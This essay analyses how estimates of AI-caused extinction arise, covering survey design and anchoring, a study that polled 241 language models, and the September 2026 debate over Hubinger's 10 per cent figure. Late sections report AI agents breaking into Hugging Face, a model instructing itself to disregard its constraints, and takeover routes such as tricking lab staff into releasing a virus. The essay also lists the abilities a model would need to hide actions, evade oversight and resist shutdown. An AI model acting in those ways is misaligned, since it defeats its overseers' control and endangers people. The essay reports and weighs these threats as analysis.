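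AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to answer the surveys of AI researchers. If the extra money brought in many who would otherwise have ignored the invitation, and they gave the same probabilities as the other respondents, there would be little non-response bias to worry about.

None of this would show who is right about the risk, and the nearest substitute is to check forecasters' accuracy on other questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. If the members who give high estimates of the risk also proved quickest to revise their other forecasts in the right direction, their estimates would deserve more weight. The 2022 tournament has so far shown no link between forecasters' accuracy and how high they rate the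 risk, but the panel's monthly forecasts will allow a much larger test.

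## How question wording and answer scales change the number

People seldom have a probability of human extinction ready before somebody asks for one, and the form of the question can change their answer far more than four months of debate did in the 2022 tournament. Alongside that tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. It then went back to the same group with a different method. People saw about ten examples of known probabilities, including the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. Then they filled in the X in "a 1 in X chance" for each risk. These are the medians:

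| Risk by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

The lower figures may not reflect what people believed. At a constant risk of 1 in 15 million every 78 years, humanity could expect to last about 1.2 billion years. By comparison, the extinction rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals imply that a species lasts 0.6 to 2.5 million years on average.

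The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it's unclear from the test which mattered more. To find out, researchers could give some people rare examples as percentages (0.0003 per cent for lightning) and others common examples as odds (1 in 6 for the roll of a die). Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a partial check in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#200*). His team removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number left. They may have misjudged the risk badly, or they may have meant only that it was very low.

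People can give high numbers just as loosely. Karger recalled an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, then gave about 15 per cent.

When Karger spoke, the institute had not tried the second method on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected superforecasters to be less affected because they are more used to probabilities. The superforecasters could already express very small chances as percentages, since their median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001 per cent. But another commenter replied that a drop of six powers of ten is so large that even a much smaller effect would matter. If a change of format lowered the AI experts' 3 per cent by a factor of only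 a thousand, their estimate would be about 1 in 33,000.

### Why 1 per cent looks like the smallest answer

People treat an answer scale as a hint about which answers are normal. In a German experiment that the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published in 1985, people reported how much television they watched each day. One group's highest option was "more than 2½ hours", and 16 per cent chose it. Another group's lowest option was "up to 2½ hours", and 38 per cent chose a higher one.

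Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1 per cent because it is the smallest whole number above zero on a percentage scale, but might answer "one in a million" to a question about odds. AGB, who has a background in finance, imagined a world in which people stated probabilities in basis points. The usual number for something very unlikely might then be 1 basis point, which is a hundredth of 1 per cent. A participant in that discussion replied that the burden of proof grows as anyone's confidence approaches 100 per cent, whatever the units. AGB answered that people who counted in millionths would worry about being too confident only near 999,999, and asked what calculation justified stopping at 99 per cent.

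Some survey formats make small probabilities awkward to enter. In 2022 AI Impacts had researchers divide 100 per cent among several possible outcomes of advanced AI. A researcher who thought the worst outcome had a one in a million chance would have had to enter 0.0001 and make the other answers add up to 99.9999, which is much harder than rounding to 0 or 1.

Random error also pushes small probabilities up. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and that they misread each case with a small chance d. If the true probability is p, the average answer is then

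(1 − 2d)p + d

With d at 5 per cent, people would on average rate an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at 5.1 per cent, one with a probability of 1 in a million at 5.0 per cent, and one with a probability of 95 per cent at 90.5 per cent. The researchers who proposed the theory tested it on judgements about Irish weather, such as how often a day is cold, windy, both or either. The errors largely cancelled out in the combination where the theory predicts they should. Nobody has memories of human extinctions to count, so the formula may not apply directly. But any error that cannot take an answer below zero will tend to raise the average of very small estimates.

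Specialists also have trouble with scales that have few labels. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes doctors who had to mark probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with the scale and seemed to space their marks partly to make them look neat. Picturing a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics instead was hardly any easier, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands, where the doctors worked.

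### Anchors

A number people have just seen can influence their estimates even when they know it is irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65.

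Published risk estimates are much better anchors than a number from a wheel of fortune because they may contain real information, which also makes them harder to ignore. The tournament's participants received earlier expert estimates as background where these existed. A figure such as Ord's one in six would raise the answer of someone who would otherwise have said one in a million and lower the answer of someone who would have said 95 per cent. People also favour round numbers such as 5 and 10, which concentrates the answers further.

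### Lists of causes

People usually give an event a higher total probability when they estimate its causes separately. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58 per cent. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32 to 53 per cent, so the separate estimates added up to 126 per cent of all deaths.

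A table that lists eleven causes of existential catastrophe can inflate estimates in the same way, though not for everyone. The tournament's superforecasters put the total risk of extinction at more than twice the sum of their estimates for the separate hazards.

People tend to underrate whatever a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed branches that had accounted for another 39 per cent, the share for "other" should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

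This is good support for the reply pessimists have made to sceptics since 2009, that a person who cannot picture any route to disaster may rate the danger too low. Failing to find a route is still some evidence of safety, especially after a serious search. But it can't justify extreme confidence on its own, because the chance of having missed a route may be far larger than the risk the search was meant to rule out.

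Detail can also lower an estimate, and tends to when people divide a single route into steps and multiply their probabilities. In some experiments, people rated an outcome as less likely once they learned the small probabilities of the separate pathways to it, even when they also knew the correct total. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and traced much of the effect to a small group of people who gave extremely low answers. Such a bias would distort a survey's mean more than its median.

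### Stories and memories

An event can never be more likely than a broader event that includes it, but a good story can make it seem more likely. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman reported that one group of people gave an average probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people within the year. Another group gave 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. Specifying an earthquake makes the disaster easier to imagine, although it excludes floods with other causes.

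A detailed scenario of an AI takeover can raise a reader's estimate even though each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely. A survey can correct for this by also asking about an AI takeover of any kind.

Skilled forecasters may have made this error about nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2100. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear disaster with at least 10 million deaths before 2045, which is equivalent to 3.6 per cent by 2100 if the yearly risk is constant. Together, these forecasts make the far larger disaster slightly more likely than the smaller one, which no single forecaster could consistently believe. This suggests that people pay too little attention to the size of the disaster,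 but it does not prove a mistake, because the two panels were different, were surveyed two years apart, and may have expected the risk to rise after 2045.

Memory has a similar influence on estimates. In 1978 Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues reported that about four in five people thought accidents killed more Americans than strokes did, although strokes killed almost twice as many. Accidents appear in the news and are easy to recall. Memory can raise or lower estimates of existential risk, since films and headlines make some dangers vivid, but nobody can remember a human extinction. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had Americans choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list. Nuclear war, which people have seen in images for eighty years, got 42 per cent and AI got 4, whereas both groups in the tournament thought AI the greater extinction risk.

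### One question to 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 language models from 33 developers the exact wording of the AI Impacts question that has no deadline. The models had to answer with a probability between 0 and 1 and could use any number of decimal places.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
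|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 0–70% | 23.0 points |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5–15.8% | 4.6 points |

The models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, and their developers' choices in aligning them, so Kauk does not treat the answers as 241 independent judgements. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appeared in 18 per cent of the models' explanations. The answers show a consensus that does not exist among people, and anyone who asks a chatbot for its estimate may mistake it for a human one.

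The models didn't simply repeat the 2023 median of 5 per cent for the question they were asked. Ten per cent was the researchers' median for the version about losing control of AI, and it is also Ord's estimate for AI. AI Impacts' newer median of 10 per cent can't explain most of the answers, because it appeared in September 2026 and half of the models had come out by early March. The prompt may also have contributed, because it listed four ways AI could cause the disaster, and such lists tend to raise people's estimates. Kauk's study has no version without the list, so it cannot show whether models react similarly.

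More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent for a model costing 3 cents per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2 per cent for one costing $16. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate, though it raised the upper end of the models' ranges. Kauk considers the possibility that better models have more accurate information about their own abilities, but the data don't show this. Newer models gave more uniform answers but not higher ones, possibly because they share more training data. Developers could test whether models are repeating published estimates by leaving those estimates out of a model's training.

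Kauk used a single English prompt, and models can be sensitive to wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports tests in which a model called Jev chose between a certain and a risky option. In one scenario it favoured certainty in all 1,000 responses. But when the researchers described the outcomes as losses instead of gains, the probability it gave to the risky option fell by 14 points if the certain option came first and by 7 if the risky one did. A shift of that size in Kauk's study could double the models' estimate or reduce it to zero.

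### A vote share reported as a probability

Researchers can also misread answers to their own questions. In its first report on its expert panel, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had forecast the percentage of panelists who would, at the end of 2030, choose rapid rather than slow or moderate progress as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the question.

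The two numbers can differ a great deal. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance. If it happens, they expect 80 per cent of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, they expect 10 per cent to say so anyway. Their best forecast of the vote share is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17 per cent

At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, later admitted answering as if the question were about the probability of rapid progress. Others probably did the same, so nobody can recover the panel's real probability from the answers. The institute corrected the wording of its report after the criticism. It defended the question itself, saying that a vote can be scored in 2030, while people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also said that the error did not greatly affect its main findings.

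The critique also objected that even the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, such as robots that could load a dishwasher. Recent advances have made that scenario look less ambitious, but the general point matches the television experiment. People infer from the options they see what range is reasonable.

The mistake matters to anyone who uses the 23 per cent to weight the panel's later estimates of AI risk under rapid and slow progress. If the panel's real probability of rapid progress were 10 per cent, the total by 2100, ignoring the moderate scenario, would fall from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. The change of scale in the public survey made a far larger difference. Asking experts separately for their own probability and for the expected vote would have avoided the problem.

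### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

Comparison events can help people who have no feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. Karger tried this with his interviewer, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000; the actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't yet know whether such comparisons help on average or just provide another anchor.

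The comparisons should cover the same period. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give an American's yearly risk of dying in an earthquake as 1 in 9 million in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. A 5 per cent risk of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 1,500 a year, so extinction would be about 6,000 times as likely as an earthquake to kill an American in a given year. If the risk by 2100 were 1 in 15 million, extinction would be about 130 times less likely than an earthquake to do so. A respondent who saw both comparisons might reject both answers and choose something in between.

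Seeing a probability in several formats gives people another chance to notice an answer they don't mean. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1 per cent, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The same confusion could also have affected people filling in X for the institute. The tournament's medians for extinction by AI are easier to compare as 3,000 and 380 in 100,000 than as 1 in 33 and 1 in 263.

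An interviewer can also ask for the probability of the total and of its parts, or of a large disaster and a larger one, and let people revise answers that conflict. Giving more weight to people whose answers obey the rules of probability can make a group's average more accurate on questions with known answers. Having people set a lower and an upper limit before giving a best estimate has been less successful. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, that order made no significant difference in eight of nine tests.

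Evidence on whether training improves forecasts is mixed. Paal reviews forecasting research in *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* and concludes that methods from forecasting tournaments reliably improve accuracy on a range of questions. But *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found no significant gain in accuracy among 214 new tournament forecasters randomly assigned to probability training, compared with 199 who got none. The training covered base rates, averaging and common biases such as overconfidence.

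Feedback works well for weather forecasters but is very slow for rare events. Someone forecasting events with a 1 in 1,000 chance would need about 3,000 independent cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one happen. Karger told 80,000 Hours that there was little or no research on how accurately people forecast at such low probabilities. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and validating better methods as future work.

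*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on these numbers at all. Karger would keep them as a starting point but widen the uncertainty around them to allow for the effect of how the question is asked. He also thinks researchers can learn which formats work by asking about rare causes of death, where records provide the answer. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low probabilities, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate forecasts than others. Karger hoped to work up to questions about extinction through intermediate ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a randomly chosen person fifty years from now, for which past records are still some guide.

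## The ten per cent statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In posts reproduced almost in full in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", but gave no probability. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under such competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

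Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In another post he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AIs take over building better AIs.

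Other specialists agreed without giving numbers. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

On 9 September the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of modern AI, about Hubinger's figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton said that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that 1 per cent would be very foolish, but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

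Coxon's first post had more than 170 million views within days. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* calls this surprising, because several researchers had resigned with similar warnings since 2023 and surveys had shown for years that many AI researchers shared the fear. Coxon attributed the attention to the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents. He had also revised the posts several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share them, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon*.

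### How companies and politicians responded

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered requests for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave a fuller answer on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He warned that misaligned agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

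The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan, which does not call for a halt. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit such evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment.

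In a second essay in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He called this a small first step and an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer lame. If runaway self-improvement took six generations of models, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days, whereas Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

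The argument in Washington was mostly about who had given the warning, and the positions of Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump did not depend on whether the right figure was 10 per cent or 3 per cent. Sanders, who wanted to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, stressed that the people building the technology admitted the danger themselves. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*.

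### What the figure rests on

Hubinger gave reasons for worry but published no calculation with his estimate. His two reasons, that self-improvement is coming faster than Anthropic expected and that nobody has a plan for aligning the result, would fit many different numbers. A simple reconstruction shows what someone must believe to reach his:

P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(it kills everyone) > 10 per cent

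The second factor has to be above 20 per cent if the first is 50 per cent, or above 12.5 per cent if the first is 80 per cent. Ord got his 1 in 10 for AI by multiplying 50 per cent by 20 per cent, so Hubinger's estimate could be the same calculation with a much earlier date for the technology. But Ord's 20 per cent also covers futures in which people survive without control over their fate. Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans, which is a narrower event and should have a lower probability.

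Hubinger's estimate is more unusual than it looks. Ten per cent is also a common answer in surveys of AI researchers, but the survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

Marks, another Anthropic researcher, gave somewhat more of an argument. According to ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026), Marks said that developers can't program models to behave as they want, that models often misbehave seriously, and that companies carry on because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. The recent hacks support the point about misbehaviour, but none of this shows how likely misbehaviour is to end in extinction.

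The only reason Hinton gave was that people have never before made anything that might soon be smarter than they are. A person can consistently say that nobody can estimate a risk and still rule out 1 per cent, because they can be too uncertain to defend a low number. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent should act on the average, about 15 per cent. Without the 50, the average falls to 3.7 per cent. Uncertainty can therefore make 1 per cent hard to justify, but it doesn't single out 10 per cent, because the average depends on how much weight one gives the highest values.

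The question may have anchored Hinton, since the interviewer supplied the number, but he had already given 10 to 20 per cent on CNN in August. He also said there that anyone offering such probabilities was "just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. He told *Newsnight* that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in 10 or less. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) notes that he did not explain why the period had become so much shorter. The change matters because a 10 per cent risk spread evenly over 40 years is about 0.26 per cent a year, and over ten years it is four times that.

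### How the claim changed in retelling

Coxon had written of "the end of the decade" and Hubinger of "the next decade", and reporters soon mixed the two up. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, pairs Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline, though the article's summary correctly credits Hubinger. 凤凰网 also attributed the number to Coxon. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its main text. Shendruk (2026), who criticises the figure in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger exactly but a few lines later restates his words as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber made the opposite mistake in *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, changing Coxon's "the end of the decade"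 to "within 10 years".

These are large changes to the claim. The table shows the constant yearly risk that would add up to 10 per cent by each date, starting in September 2026:

| Deadline | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| September 2036 (the next decade) | 1.05% |
| End of 2030 | 2.4% |
| Start of 2030 | 3.1% |

A reader who took "by 2030" to mean the start of that year would have inferred a yearly risk three times as high as Hubinger implied.

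Some accounts also changed the event being estimated. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* rightly stresses that the estimate is Hubinger's and not Anthropic's, but describes it as the chance that AI "could" kill all humans. The chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone must be at least as high as the chance that it does so, and may be much higher. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent was for a catastrophic outcome, but Shendruk lists it in a table of extinction probabilities. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* likewise treats it and Hubinger's figure as "different numbers on the same claim".

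### Why ten years cannot be stretched to a century

Ten per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. If that rate lasted for a century, the total would be

1 − 0.90^10 = 65 per cent

Hubinger's statement doesn't imply this, because he fears a particular event, the arrival of a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align. Suppose companies have a 50 per cent chance of building one within ten years and are certain to build one this century. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives, and anyone who survives its arrival is safe from AI afterwards. The risk is then 10 per cent for the decade and 20 per cent for the century. If companies were instead certain to build it within the decade, and the chance of disaster were 10 per cent, the risk would be 10 per cent for both the decade and the century.

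Amodei also assumes a dangerous transition rather than a steady yearly risk when he hopes to gain a year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability". The assumption that the danger ends after the transition could be wrong. If one company aligns its superintelligence and another later fails to, the century's total risk could be far above 20 per cent, but that claim needs a separate argument.

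Another reason not to extend the figure is that people can respond to the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and so rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A forecaster can still give a probability for the outcome by predicting what people will do, as Ord did when he halved his total because he expected humanity to take the dangers more seriously. Hubinger did not say what response he was assuming.

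### Claims that nobody can test

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN, in a report Scripps News also published, that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they start to resemble religious arguments. Hinton had given an answer on *Newsnight* that lends her objection some support. Asked how AI could kill everyone, he first said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating, according to the partial transcript in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026). He mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos an AI could cause just by talking to people only after the presenter pressed him.

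Soares, who considers extinction the most likely outcome, replied in the same CNN report that the details do not matter because a self-improving AI would find methods beyond human imagination. If he is right, failing to describe the method is not evidence of safety. But the same reply could be used to dismiss almost any objection about methods, which is what Khlaaf was complaining about.

Parts of the argument can be tested, however. Researchers can measure how much of AI development is already done by AIs, and whether methods that make today's models behave still work on stronger ones. If AI research stopped speeding up, or if alignment methods kept working as models improved, Hubinger would have to lower his estimate. The overall probability is much harder to test, as is the claim that the risk is negligible.

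Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks that the risk be defined before it is tested. In the usual analysis of disasters, risk is the product of a hazard's probability, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. He argues that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard, and he finds it hard to say which outcomes would be, in Marks's phrase, "similarly bad" to extinction. Hubinger was more specific on both counts, naming superintelligence from recursive self-improvement as the hazard and the death of all humans as the outcome.

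### Obstacles to an engineered plague

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, objected on practical grounds, telling CNN that designing a virus on a computer is only the beginning. Making it requires the right steps in the right order at the right temperature, he said, and one mistake can ruin the work. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws, policing and control of the supply chains keep most people from building them.

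Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that researchers already ask AIs which laboratory experiments to run, so a cleverer and more strategic AI might trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that an AI could use an automated laboratory instead. These answers explain how an AI without hands could get a virus made, but they don't show that the virus would work. Even if it did, the AI would still need a way to deal with the survivors.

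Soares and Khlaaf had a similar exchange about nuclear weapons. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, and that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. (Her example also shows that isolation can fail when a person carries something in.) Soares answered that he was worried about an AI that could build its own weapons from almost nothing.

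Xing's objection is strong against the idea that a model like today's could exterminate humanity, but weaker against the idea that a superintelligence could, because the controls he describes have only ever had to stop people. Still, anyone who puts the chance of every human dying within ten years above 10 per cent has to allow time for the AI to appear, gain the physical means to kill everyone, and do it. Each obstacle makes that deadline harder to meet, even if it would not protect people indefinitely.

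### False precision

Shendruk calls the 10 per cent figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights, but there is no past extinction caused by AI on which to base an estimate. She thinks averaging many experts' estimates doesn't help, because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. She adds that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. That comparison is weak, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

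Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that journalists take Hubinger's percentage for an expert estimate because he is the head of alignment science, although he finished college in 2019 and no field has a record of predicting such events. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants developers to warn people without numbers. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared Coxon to an air-conditioning technician answering questions about climate change.

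More experience would not settle the question. Hinton has worked on AI for decades and finds 10 per cent reasonable, while Yann LeCun, another eminent researcher, thinks every such figure is a wild guess and that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Leaving out the numbers would also have drawbacks. Christiano's "meaningful risk" could mean 2 per cent or 30, so readers can't tell whether he agrees with Hubinger. A number at least lets them compare the two and ask for reasons. And ">10%" is not very precise, since it covers everything from 11 per cent to near-certainty. Still, Shendruk and Gold are right that the audience may take it for a measurement. Hinton stated his doubts clearly on *Newsnight*, but the presenter left them out when she repeated his 10 per cent answer back to him.

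### Whether alarm serves the companies

Many critics suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound extremely powerful. Cynics in the L.A. Times article suggested that the big companies want regulation that keeps out new competitors. Shendruk thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harms happening now, such as fraud using faked videos, and from the question of who profits.

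Coxon had denied from the start that this was a marketing stunt. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he left after about four months there and two months before his shares would have vested. That argument doesn't apply to Hubinger and Marks, who stayed. But saying publicly that Anthropic has no plan for aligning the technology it is racing to build seems unlikely to attract investors. Benthall, who also noticed the timing, grants that such fears were among the motives of many of the companies' founders long before the companies had shares to sell.

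The suspicion is more useful for judging the policies than for judging the probability. Embedded evaluators and shared standards might suit established companies, which can afford them, and Amodei also wants to limit China's access to advanced chips. Those are good reasons to examine his plan for self-interest, but they don't show whether Hubinger's estimate is too high, because a person can profit from a true warning.

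### Low risk now, high risk within ten years

Hubinger called the risk from present models low, repeating what Anthropic had written in its latest Risk Report. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, according to Scribner. Scribner explains that to become that dangerous, an AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. On this view, people are safe for now mainly because the models are too weak. The companies' safeguards are a smaller reason, since both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations after the summer's break-ins to add monitoring and guardrails, according to Fortune.

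That reasoning makes it easy to hold a low estimate for today together with a high one for the next ten years. If the risk were low because developers had learned to align their models, it might stay low as the models improved. If it is low because the models are too weak, it will rise with their abilities unless alignment or safeguards improve as well. Here is one possible pattern of yearly risks, chosen only as an illustration:

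| Period | Risk in each year |
|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | 0.1% |
| Years 3–5 | 3% |
| Years 6–10 | 0.3% |

The total is

1 − (0.999^2 × 0.97^3 × 0.997^5) = 10.3 per cent

Someone with these beliefs could call the present risk low and still agree with Hubinger. The average of 1 per cent a year would be ten times their estimate for the first two years and a third of their estimate for the next three.

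Because today's models are weak, a low risk now is a poor reason to expect the middle years to be safe. Their weakness doesn't show how dangerous those years will be, which depends on what the stronger models turn out to be like.

Some people who have worked at the companies expect much stronger models soon. Financial Express reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay of 6 September that internal results had made him more confident that progress at the current pace could extend into recursive self-improvement. According to the Center for AI Safety, he worries about losing control, but OpenAI is pursuing self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that in aggressive scenarios things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times.

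In July, before Coxon resigned, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some of the companies' founders, signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, according to the L.A. Times. The week after his resignation, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment, including an unreleased model that had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints", Scripps News reports.

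All of this is consistent with a low estimate for the models of September 2026. We would expect it if the models' weakness is the main protection and may soon disappear. But a model that disregards its constraints may still be far too weak to defeat everyone who would try to stop it, and even rapid self-improvement would not necessarily lead to extinction.
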